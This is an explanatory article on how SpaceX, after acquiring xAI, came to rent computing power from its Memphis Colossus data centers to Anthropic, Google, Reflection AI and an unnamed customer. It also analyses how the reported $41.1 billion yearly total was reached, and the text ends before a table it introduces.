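# SpaceX's contracts to rent out AI computing power, and the $41.1 billion a year they were said to bring by September 2026

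## How SpaceX came to own AI data centers

SpaceX, the American company Elon Musk founded in 2002, launches rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink. Since February 2026 it has also owned Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, which had built two very large data center complexes in the Memphis area, Colossus and Colossus II, to train its Grok models. In May 2026 SpaceX began renting part of their capacity to other AI developers, starting with Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. By September the reported value of these contracts had reached $41.1 billion a year, more than twice SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

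### What an AI data center contains

Most of the computation in an AI data center takes place in GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The GPUs in Memphis come from Nvidia. They depend on ordinary processors, storage, cooling, electricity, and a network fast enough for thousands of GPUs to work on one job. The industry calls the combined capacity of all this "compute", or computing power, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, defines it similarly. Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, an article sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, described the first installation in Memphis as a multi-billion-dollar cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

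An AI model needs computing power for training and for inference. In training, computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of GPUs working in step for weeks or months. SpaceX therefore stresses that its clusters are "coherent", meaning that the chips act together as one machine. Inference is the computation a trained model performs each time it answers a user. A single request needs few chips, and a company can spread requests over many sites, but the load rises with the number of users. It has also risen since 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer a question.

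The same GPUs can do both jobs, for any company's models. That is what makes a data center built for Grok rentable at all.

There are two common ways to state the size of such a site, both rough. The first is to count GPUs, but chips differ between generations. Fortune (2024) described Nvidia's H200 as roughly twice as powerful as the H100, so two sites with the same number of GPUs can have very different amounts of computing power. The second is to give the electrical power the equipment draws, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). This measure is useful because electricity is often the scarcest input.

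SpaceX publishes a figure of this second kind, which it calls nameplate compute draw. It is the number of GPUs installed at the end of a period multiplied by the "all-in" power draw of each. If each GPU, with its share of the surrounding server, drew 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 of them would have a nameplate compute draw of 150 megawatts. The measure leaves out cooling, lighting and losses in power distribution, so a site running at full load needs more electricity than this. It also counts idle GPUs the same as busy ones, so it doesn't measure how heavily the chips are used.

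### From Colossus to the stock market

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released its first model, Grok-1, that November. To catch up with older rivals, it needed a lot of computing power quickly. On 2 September 2024, Musk announced that xAI's Colossus data center had come online with 100,000 H100 GPUs, 122 days after work began, and that it would double to 200,000 GPUs within months. Its first big task was to train Grok-3.

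xAI saved time by moving into the shell of an existing factory in Memphis. It also generated almost all of the electricity on site, where other builders often wait for a connection to the grid. It then used the same methods for Colossus II, a set of data centers in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and had the first cluster there running in 91 days. SpaceX sets these times against an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an empty site. The comparison is somewhat generous to Colossus, which did not start from an empty site, and both of SpaceX's figures run only to the first working cluster. Still, the growth was fast by any standard. Nameplate capacity went from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 0.8 a year later, and reached about 1.0 gigawatt in March 2026. By then xAI was using Colossus II to train Grok 5, and Quiroz-Gutierrez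 (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, reported a plan for an eventual one million GPUs across the complex.

While xAI was building data centers, it went through two mergers, both with other Musk companies. On 28 March 2025 it merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, by acquiring X's parent company. The merger gave Grok a large audience and a steady supply of new posts to draw on. It also added an advertising business to what had been an AI laboratory, which matters when reading the accounts.

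On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI in turn. According to DW, the announcement gave no financial terms, so the available figures come from press and analysts' reports. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, describes an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $250 billion, and Fortune (2026) put the combined company's reported value at $1.25 trillion. Musk said the purpose was to put data centers into orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. He argued that the electricity AI needs could not come from Earth "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment". SpaceX expects to launch the first data-center satellites in 2028 at the earliest. Asplund sees a more immediate motive in giving xAI's investors shares in a company that was about to go public, and so a way to turn their stakes into cash.

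SpaceX then went public on 12 June 2026, selling more than 555 million shares at $135 each and raising about $75 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day on the Nasdaq at $160.95, up 19%, and Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026) put the company's market value that evening at around $2.2 trillion. Musk kept control, with about 82% of the votes by the prospectus's estimate. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose its accounts and material contracts, and most of what is known about the rental business comes from SpaceX's filings.

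### The accounts for 2025

SpaceX's accounts for 2025 include xAI, although SpaceX did not own it that year. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX restated its past results as though xAI and X had always belonged to it. The figures below therefore give a baseline for the merged company before the first rental contract. They come from the prospectus as SpaceX first filed it and from Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of revenue by segment.

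| Segment, 2025 | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) | Capital expenditure ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (Starlink) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Space (rockets and spacecraft) | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| AI (Grok, X, data centers) | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
| Whole company | 18.7 | −2.6 | 20.7 |

Rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the column of profits and losses.

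Starlink was the only segment that made an operating profit, and that profit did not cover the AI segment's loss. More than half of the AI segment's revenue came from advertising on X, which brought in $1,844 million of the $3,201 million total, according to *Financial Review* (2026), an outside compilation of the prospectus figures. The remaining $1,357 million was listed as "AI solutions and infrastructure", which SpaceX described as subscriptions to X and Grok, data licenses, and fees from software developers who build on Grok.

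Capital expenditure is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, power plant and chips. Instead of counting it all as a cost in the year of purchase, the company spreads it over the life of the asset and records each year's share as depreciation. The AI segment's operating loss of about $6.4 billion already includes some $3.6 billion of depreciation and similar charges, mostly on earlier purchases, so adding the loss to the $12.7 billion of capital expenditure would count some spending twice. The 2025 purchases will also add depreciation to the costs of later years. The segment's capital expenditure grew from less than half a billion dollars in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025, when xAI invested about four dollars for every dollar of revenue in the segment.

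### How renting works, and how to read the figures

A company that rents out computing power keeps and runs the building, the chips and the power supply. The customer gets the use of a set number of GPUs and keeps all rights to the models and data it loads onto them. SpaceX calls such a contract a cloud services agreement. The customer pays a fixed monthly fee, however much it uses the chips. During the first months, known as the ramp, the fee is reduced because the owner is still handing over capacity. One or both sides can end the contract early by giving notice. In the agreements with Anthropic, the full fee is $1.25 billion a month, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

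Sean Cray, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium to companies that need capacity immediately, because demand exceeds supply and a large data center can take years to build.

Companies whose main business is renting out GPUs are called neoclouds. CoreWeave is the best known. The term distinguishes them from the older cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out all kinds of computing and have other large businesses. SpaceX rents out part of its data centers as a neocloud does, but it also trains its own models in them and earns most of its money from other businesses.

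Reports on these contracts use several measures of income, which differ widely. Suppose a data center signs a customer for 24 months from 1 October. The customer pays $5 million a month during a two-month ramp-up and $10 million a month after that, and may leave at any time on three months' notice. On 31 December, the position is as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue earned so far | 5 + 5 + 10 | $20 million |
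| Annualized run rate | 12 × 10 | $120 million |
| Fees for all the months left in the contract | 21 × 10 | $210 million |
| Fees still due if the customer gives notice that day | 3 × 10 | $30 million |

Revenue is what the owner has earned by delivering the service. The annualized run rate (ARR) is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It matches the year's actual revenue only if the next eleven months resemble the latest one. Backlog is contracted revenue that the company has not yet earned, as counted in its accounts. In the example, it could be $210 million or $30 million, depending on how the accounts treat the customer's right to leave.

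The cloud services agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter of 2026 carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales and delivered $1.6 billion of revenue that quarter, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The backlog of the whole company, including rockets and satellites, was $47.5 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). On the August earnings call, Musk forecast $1 trillion in revenue by 2030 and specified that he meant revenue, not run rate, Fortune (2026) reported. The $100 billion target for December 2026 that his chief financial officer discussed on the same call was a run rate.

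The payback period is the time an investment takes to return its cost. If the small data center cost $240 million to build and equip, a fee of $10 million a month returns that sum in 24 months at the full rate. With $2 million a month subtracted for electricity, staff and repairs, it takes 30 months, by which time the contract has run out. The choice of which costs to count can change the result even more. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives a payback period of only 2.2 months, even at double the $2.7 million per megawatt that SpaceX had disclosed. But $2.7 million cannot have paid for the chips, because a megawatt powers several hundred GPUs that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

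## The contracts with Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI

Between early May and late June 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to the AI developers Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. At the full monthly fees that SpaceX first disclosed, the three contracts come to $2.32 billion a month, or about $27.8 billion a year. A fourth contract, with a customer SpaceX did not name when it announced the deal, accounts for the rest of the $41.1 billion.

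SpaceX had made one earlier deal to share its GPUs. In April 2026 it agreed to supply computing power to Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes AI software for programmers, in return for an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus of 3 June, the two companies would also work together on AI models, including Grok, and Cursor would receive $10 billion in fees if SpaceX gave up the option. SpaceX later bought Cursor, so it is now one of SpaceX's own businesses rather than a rental customer.

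Outsiders know the Anthropic contracts only from summaries, because SpaceX did not file the documents themselves. On 29 May the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States, asked SpaceX what thought it had given to filing them. SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the agreements were made in the ordinary course of business and that the rules did not require SpaceX to file them. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), describes this exchange and compares the two companies' accounts of the deal, which differ in several places, partly because the deal kept growing.

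### Anthropic: first Colossus, then part of Colossus II

Anthropic announced on its website on 6 May that it would get all the computing capacity at Colossus, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The announcement gave no price, end date or exit terms. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) dates the signing to 3 May, while SpaceX's prospectus gives only "May 2026".

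Colossus has several kinds of GPU. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* lists H100s and H200s, which belong to an older Nvidia generation, and GB200s, which combine newer GPUs with an Nvidia processor. This mixture may help to explain why SpaceX was willing to rent out the site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and data-link delays when it tried to connect Colossus to its other data centers. Such delays hamper training far more than inference, and Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly for inference, to serve Claude subscribers.

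Within two weeks the deal also covered the second site, Colossus II. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, wrote on X that the company would take GB200 capacity there and add to it throughout June. Verdict and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) both treat this as an expansion of the original arrangement.

SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May, in the first public version of its prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up, according to the passage that Willison (2026), a programmer, copied onto his blog that day. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive.

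SpaceX did not disclose the size of the reduction, so the total can only be estimated as a range. The 35 months from July 2026 through May 2029 come to $43.75 billion at the full fee, and the two ramp months could add up to $2.5 billion. Bloomberg's figure of nearly $45 billion falls within that range.

### What SpaceX changed in its prospectus

In the amended prospectus of 3 June, SpaceX revised the paragraph on Anthropic to specify approximately 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across both sites, along with the accompanying processors, storage and networking. In the May version, either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, but in the June version that right began only after an initial three months.

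The contract may not have changed between those dates. On 28 May Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period. Three fixed months followed by 90 days' notice come to about 180 days, so the May summary more likely left out the waiting period. Under the June terms, either side could give notice from about August and end the contract by early November 2026.

SpaceX also made a smaller change to how it described the capacity. The Deep Dive quotes its original filing on the opportunity to "monetize unused compute capacity". By June, SpaceX was instead describing "a portion of the compute capacity", which it said it could reassign to its own projects if needed. "Unused" may no longer have been accurate, because Anthropic was by then renting at Colossus II, where xAI was training Grok 5.

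Anthropic's announcement gave the figures that most press reports repeat, 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, which describe Colossus alone. SpaceX's figure of 325,000 GPUs covers both Colossus and Colossus II. If Anthropic rented all of Colossus, the difference implies roughly 105,000 GPUs at Colossus II. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* pairs the $1.25 billion fee with the smaller count, but the fee already covered the expansion, so a price per GPU calculated from those two figures is almost 50% too high.

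The clause that leaves Anthropic the rights to its models and data matters more here than it would with most computing providers, because SpaceX develops a competing model and runs the machines that Claude runs on. The clause covers ownership, which does not by itself stop an operator's staff from reaching data on a server. That takes encryption and limits on who can log in.

### How Anthropic's commitment grew

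By the autumn these terms were out of date. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so it had to tell investors about its large commitments. At the end of September, Reuters saw documents in which the company put its SpaceX contract at up to $84.5 billion, nearly twice the earlier total. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which relays the Reuters report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Anthropic could still leave on 90 days' notice. It also puts Anthropic's planned spending on AI infrastructure at no less than $518 billion over ten years, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the other suppliers. SpaceX would therefore receive at most about a sixth of that spending.

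The figure had risen again by 26 October, when Anthropic filed its registration statement with the SEC. According to the filing, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX's AI subsidiary between May and October, and had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. The fee would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. This fee covers all the agreements, so it replaces the $1.25 billion.

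The exit terms also changed. Neither company can give notice until an initial period ends, in January or March 2027 depending on the agreement. The notice period is still 90 days, so the agreements can end in early April and at the end of May 2027 at the earliest, about five to seven months later than under the June terms.

It is less clear when the amended agreements end if nobody cancels them. The original end date was May 2029. Of the $120.5 billion total, $93 billion would come from the 30 months from December 2026 through May 2029, at $3.1 billion a month. The remaining $27.5 billion would have to come from the seven months from May through November 2026, but even at the full new rate those months would bring in only $21.7 billion, and Anthropic was surely paying less for most of the ramp. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that spending the whole $120.5 billion would take until sometime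 between late July and early December 2029. Either the parties have extended the agreements past May 2029, or the "up to" figure includes a good deal of money that Anthropic may never spend.

SpaceX's accounts suggest that the larger payments had begun by the summer. In its third-quarter report, filed on 22 October, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue to a buyer of computing power it called only "Customer B". A week later Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). SpaceX's revenue for the quarter was $14.575 billion, so Customer B's share was about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. That is a third more than the fee in the prospectus and just over half the $3.1 billion due from December.

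SpaceX has not confirmed the new terms. According to Cape Fear Advisors, none of SpaceX's filings since the prospectus names Anthropic. In its August report, SpaceX described its cloud services agreements only in general terms, saying they can be terminated on notice after an initial period of "a number of months". That wording fits both the three months in the June terms and the longer periods in Anthropic's filing.

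### Google: a contract with a delivery date

SpaceX signed its agreement with Google on 5 June, a week before its shares began trading, and disclosed it the same day in a supplement to the prospectus. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with processors, memory and other equipment. The full fee is $920 million a month, starting in October 2026 and running to the end of June 2029. That comes to $30.4 billion over 33 months, which Bloomberg rounded to $30 billion in *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google would pay a reduced, undisclosed fee during the ramp-up, which ran until the end of September.

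Google may seem a surprising customer for SpaceX, because it owns some of the largest data centers in the world and rents computing power to others, including Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Google said it needed "bridge capacity" to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. Bridge capacity is a temporary supply that covers a shortage until a company's own equipment is ready. The contract's term of nearly three years is rather long for a temporary supply, but the exit clause would let Google leave much sooner.

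The terms of the agreement that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the supplement commit SpaceX to a number of GPUs by a certain date, but not to a particular building. The Next Web presents the agreement as a second deal for Colossus. Anthropic announced its own deal on 6 May, not in late May as the same article says, and the price came out later that month.

SpaceX had until 30 September to give Google access to the agreed number of GPUs. The Star's *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) describes what would happen if it missed the deadline. SpaceX would first have a one-month grace period, to the end of October, to make up the shortfall. If GPUs were still missing after that, Google could either end the agreement immediately, without the usual 90 days' notice, or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionally less. For example, if SpaceX had delivered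 88,000 GPUs, four-fifths of the total, the monthly fee would have fallen from $920 million to $736 million.

If SpaceX delivered in full, neither party could give notice until after 31 December 2026. From then on, either could end the agreement on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. A notice served on 1 January 2027 would take effect at the start of April, after six months at the full fee.

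SpaceX had 117 days from signing to deliver, which was tight if it had to build from nothing, since the first clusters in Memphis had taken three to four months. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 110,000 GPUs draw about a fifth of a gigawatt. SpaceX had around one gigawatt in Memphis in the spring, but Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs and training Grok already took up much of it. How much SpaceX had to build for Google depended on how much of the rest was free and what was already under construction in June.

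The public record does not show for certain whether SpaceX met the date. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the AI segment's third-quarter revenue of $7.6 billion partly to the reported deals with Anthropic and Google. Google's full fee began only in October, so any revenue from Google in that quarter must have come from the ramp. This suggests that SpaceX had handed over some of the GPUs by then, but it does not show that all 110,000 were ready on 30 September.

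The accounts do not show how much of the segment's revenue came from Google. Subtracting Customer B's $5.03 billion and three months of fees from Reflection AI leaves about $2.1 billion, which covers Google, advertising on X, subscriptions to Grok, sales by Cursor and any other customers.

On 29 October Stanciuc wrote that Google "pays about $920M" a month, the full fee, which Google would owe only for the full number of GPUs. She may have been repeating the price in the original contract. However, her article appeared just before the grace period ended and mentions neither a missed deadline nor a lower fee. SpaceX probably delivered the GPUs on time, or at least within the extra month.

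Google, like Anthropic, keeps ownership of its content, AI models and associated data, including all intellectual property rights. The clause is worded so similarly to the one in Anthropic's agreements that it is probably SpaceX's standard term. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both compete directly with Grok, so neither company would likely accept a contract without such a clause.

### Reflection AI: a smaller customer at Colossus II

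Reflection AI is much younger than Google and far less well known than Anthropic. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, founded it to build open-weight models that can match the best in the industry, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of Claude and Gemini.

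News of the contract came out on 22 June. After a short ramp-up, Reflection was to pay $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). In return it got immediate access to GB300 chips and related hardware at Colossus II. The GB300, which Axios describes as a high-end chip for reasoning models, succeeds the GB200 that Anthropic was taking at the same site. SpaceX's other two customers use their rented GPUs largely to serve existing users, while Reflection still has to build the models it hopes to become known for, which takes a lot of training. Axios notes that Reflection now gets its computing power from the same source as the companies it wants to compete with.

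Reports disagree about when the contract ends. eWeek, citing Bloomberg, gives May 2029, the month in which Anthropic's original agreements were to end. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, gives the end of 2029 and a total of roughly $6.3 billion, a figure that also appears in eWeek's headline. If that total is correct, the later date must be right, because the 42 months from July 2026 through December 2029, at $150 million each, come to exactly $6.3 billion. A contract ending in May 2029 would last 35 months and total $5.25 billion.

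Either side can end the Reflection contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months, a pattern SpaceX describes for its cloud services agreements in general. If the three months run from 1 July, notice became possible in October 2026, and the contract could end around the turn of the year at the earliest. In early December, it was thus the only one of the three contracts that either party could already cancel. It is also by far the smallest, with a fee about an eighth of Anthropic's original fee.

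Nvidia is an investor in Reflection and also makes the chips that SpaceX bought and now rents to Reflection (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Some of the money Nvidia put into the startup may therefore go to SpaceX as rent, and then back to Nvidia when SpaceX orders more chips. The contract is still real, and Reflection does get to use the GPUs. But Reflection relies more on investors to pay for its contract than Google or Anthropic does, and Nvidia, one of those investors, benefits when SpaceX expands.

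### The terms side by side

The table gives the terms as they stood in early December 2026 and includes Anthropic's original terms where the amendments replaced them. The totals assume that each contract runs to its end date.

| | Anthropic | Google | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 6 May 2026; price on 20 May; larger commitment in the filing of 26 October | 5 June 2026 | 22 June 2026 |
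| Site | Colossus and Colossus II | Not specified | Colossus II |
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 under the June terms | About 110,000 | GB300s, number not disclosed |
| Full monthly fee | Originally $1.25 billion; about $3.1 billion from December 2026 | $920 million from October 2026 | $150 million from 1 July 2026 |
| Ramp at a reduced fee | Originally May and June 2026; as amended, until full delivery, expected in December | Until the end of September 2026 | Before 1 July 2026 |
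| End date | Originally May 2029; now "into 2029" | June 2029 | End of 2029 |
| Total | Originally $43.75–46.25 billion; now up to $120.5 billion | About $30.4 billion, plus the ramp | About $6.3 billion |
| Either side can give 90 days' notice | Originally after three months; now after periods ending in January and March 2027 | After 31 December 2026 | After the first three months |
| Main use | Inference for Claude subscribers | Bridge capacity for Gemini Enterprise | Building open-weight models |

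## The unnamed customer and the $41.1 billion total

Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said at the Goldman Sachs Communacopia and Technology Conference on 10 September 2026 that SpaceX had closed a fourth hosting deal earlier that month. According to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026), the deal would bring in $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, or roughly $13.3 billion a year. Johnsen did not name the customer, but he said the deal made him more confident that SpaceX would reach its $100 billion target by the end of the year.

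Johnsen seems to use "hosting" as his everyday word for a cloud services agreement. In SpaceX's (2026) transcript of its August earnings call, he called the agreements signed in the second quarter, with Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, "new hosting deals". If the September contract has the usual exit terms, either side could give notice from 1 March 2027 and end the contract on 30 May, after six months of fees worth about $6.7 billion.

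The price gives a rough idea of how much computing power the customer gets. Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU, and at that rate $1.11 billion would rent about 133,000 of them. At Anthropic's original rate of about $3,800, it would rent nearly 290,000. The smaller number is more likely, since Johnsen said in August that SpaceX was getting "increasingly favorable economics" with each agreement it signed. Running 133,000 GPUs would take about a quarter of a gigawatt, based on Cape Fear Advisors' estimate of the power Google's GPUs draw.

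Musk gave another basis for an estimate on the August call, when he guessed that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would bring in $30 to $50 per watt. He didn't specify a period, but the amount makes sense as a yearly figure, which would put the September contract at 270 to 440 megawatts. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of nameplate capacity at the end of June and expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. On either estimate, this customer would take a large part of the added capacity.

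### How the four fees make $41.1 billion

The total is twelve times the full monthly fee of each contract, using the fees that were public in September.

| Customer | Monthly fee ($ billion) | Twelve months ($ billion) | Full fee from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.25 | 15.0 | July 2026 |
| Google | 0.92 | 11.0 | October 2026 |
| Reflection AI | 0.15 | 1.8 | July 2026 |
| Unnamed customer | 1.11 | 13.3 | December 2026 |
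| All four | 3.43 | 41.1 | |

Multiplying the combined monthly fee of $3.43 billion by twelve gives $41.16 billion, which rounds to $41.2 billion. Adding the four rounded yearly amounts gives exactly $41.1 billion.

The starting dates matter more than the rounding. When Johnsen spoke, only Anthropic and Reflection had reached the full fees in the table, and their fees together come to $16.8 billion a year. Google was still in its ramp-up period, and the unnamed customer would not start paying for almost three months. So the $41.1 billion was a projection for December onward, and by December Anthropic's fee was due to be far higher than the one in the table.

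Sources differ on who first gave the total. ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026), a Russian article that relays the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, reports that Johnsen himself told the conference that yearly revenue from renting out AI capacity had already reached $41.1 billion. That can't have been true in September. Basenor's *SpaceX Lands $13.3B/Year AI Compute Deal Starting December 2026* (2026) shows a post on X in which Sawyer Merritt, an investor who follows Musk's companies closely, gives $41.1 billion as a projection. The post appears to date from the day of the talk. Basenor puts the talk on a Wednesday, but SpaceX (2026) had scheduled it for Thursday 10 September, shortly after noon in California.

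Merritt may have passed on what Johnsen said, but it is more likely that somebody outside SpaceX added up the contracts. The press had been doing so since the summer. In July, Fortune (2026) put the Anthropic and Google contracts together at about $26 billion a year, and adding the Reflection and new customer contracts to that is quick.

The $1.25 billion figure for Anthropic is also a problem. Anthropic, as "Customer B", was already paying about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, so Johnsen would have known in September that the figure was out of date. A total from SpaceX's own books would probably have been higher, unless he used only fees that were already public. The safest account is that Johnsen supplied the $1.11 billion and other people supplied the $41.1 billion.

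### The $6.7 billion signed in July

The September contract was the fourth only if one leaves out a deal Johnsen had disclosed to investors five weeks earlier. On the August call, he said that SpaceX had "already contracted an additional $6.7 billion of Cloud Services revenue" since the start of the third quarter. The money would come in over six months and begin ramping up in October. Later in the call, he said SpaceX had signed the deal in the first couple of weeks of July. He did not name the customer or give the number of GPUs or the monthly fee.

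Spread evenly over six months, $6.7 billion is $1.12 billion a month, almost exactly the fee he announced in September. At that rate, a full year comes to $13.4 billion. Adding that to the first three contracts in August would have given $41.2 billion, almost the same as the September total of $41.1 billion, before the September contract existed.

Bavto (2026), writing for the data-center site Baxtel the day after the call, mentioned the July business alongside the Anthropic and Google contracts. September reports left it out of the count, perhaps because it had neither a named customer nor a monthly price. The News International, Basenor and ServerNews all counted the new deal as the fourth.

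The two announcements could describe separate contracts. If so, the $41.1 billion total leaves one out, and the total at the same published fees would be about $54.5 billion. Johnsen may instead have described a single arrangement twice. SpaceX and the customer might have agreed on the main terms in July and signed the final contract in September, with a ramp-up in October and November and the full fee from 1 December. That would explain why the amounts are so close, and SpaceX set up its other contracts in a similar way.

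The dates Johnsen gave suggest two separate arrangements. He said in August that the July business was already contracted, and in September that the new deal had closed that month. One starts in October and the other in December.

The ramp also supports this conclusion. If a single contract began in October, with a full fee of $1.11 billion a month from December, the four months from December through March would bring in $4.44 billion. October and November would have to bring in the other $2.26 billion, or $1.13 billion each, which is more than the full fee even though the fee was supposed to be reduced in those months. A single contract fits only if the six months begin in December, after the ramp. That isn't the natural meaning of what Johnsen said, although executives don't always speak precisely on earnings calls.

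SpaceX's third-quarter revenue cannot settle the matter, because the quarter ended on 30 September, before either start date. Gerut reported that the AI segment's revenue nearly tripled from the second quarter and passed Starlink's even without these two additions, though part of the increase came from the purchase of Cursor.

There were probably two contracts, or at least two separate additions to what SpaceX had sold. But $54.5 billion is not necessarily a better total than $41.1 billion, because it counts a full year of the July business at the same rate, and Johnsen promised only six months.

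Those six months may be a minimum term. The agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter would be worth more than $80 billion if they all ran to their end dates, but the company reported only $14.1 billion in contracted sales for them, according to SiliconANGLE. SpaceX therefore seems to count roughly what customers must pay before they can leave. Customers usually commit for about six months, so Johnsen's remarks would include only six months of revenue from a July contract, even if its end date were years away.

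The $6.7 billion may also cover more than one contract. On the call, JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth referred to it as "incremental compute deals", and neither Musk nor Johnsen corrected the plural. A new contract also may not mean a new customer. Johnsen listed the July business separately from the deals SpaceX had already announced with Google and Anthropic, but either company could have signed another contract.

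### Who the September customer might be

SpaceX described the customer only as an AI business, according to ServerNews, and the name has apparently not become public since. Few companies can pay $13.3 billion a year for computing power, which limits the candidates.

Microsoft is the candidate with the best-documented link to SpaceX. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that SpaceX held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft. The timing fits a contract signed in September. Microsoft also has the money, and it already rents GPUs from neoclouds such as CoreWeave to supplement its own data centers. But the evidence shows only that the companies held talks, and many such talks don't lead to a contract.

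ServerNews mentions rumors from July that SpaceX was negotiating a deal with the Pentagon, which could be worth billions of dollars, to provide computing power for the American military. The Pentagon is a poor match for the September contract because a government department is hard to describe as "an AI business".

The unnamed customer may be OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but this is a guess by elimination, with little evidence beyond the company's size and needs. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power and rents it from many suppliers. Musk helped found the company and later sued it, which makes a contract awkward, although he has been willing to rent to Anthropic and Google, which are also direct competitors.

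Google looks less likely to be the unnamed customer. Popa (2026) reports in *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* that Musk said in late November that Google wanted to rent more capacity on top of its $920 million a month. If Google had already signed for another $1.11 billion a month in September, the article would probably have described a much larger existing deal.

The remaining candidate is Anthropic, which fits the dates and amounts well. Its amended agreements raise its monthly fee to about $3.1 billion in December, when the unnamed customer starts to pay. That is $1.85 billion more than the original fee, enough to include a contract for $1.11 billion.

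The exit dates match as well. The last of Anthropic's agreements can end no earlier than the end of May 2027, which is also the earliest exit that SpaceX's usual terms would allow for a contract starting on 1 December. Anthropic's other agreements allow notice from January 2027, which fits a contract starting in October, like the business SpaceX signed in July. However, the July and September contracts together come to at least $2.23 billion a month. The increase in Anthropic's fee is large enough to cover either contract in full, but not both, unless the companies also lowered the original fee.

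There would also have been a reason for discretion, because in September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had not yet disclosed how much it had agreed to spend with SpaceX.

However, Insider Monkey's *SpaceX Says a Mystery AI Customer Adds $1.11 Billion a Month* calls the customer new, and The News International counts a fourth customer. Both may have assumed that a new, unnamed deal meant a new company. But the evidence for Anthropic is circumstantial. SpaceX offers much the same exit terms to everyone, and any customer waiting for new GPUs in late 2026 might have had a December start date. Anthropic and Microsoft are the two plausible candidates, and public information does not show which one it is.

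### What the contracts could bring in from December

The total depends on who the customer is. If the customer is Anthropic, the $1.11 billion is already part of the $3.1 billion a month in Anthropic's filing, and adding it would count it twice. The table shows the yearly rate from December under different assumptions, with Google and Reflection paying their published fees in every case.

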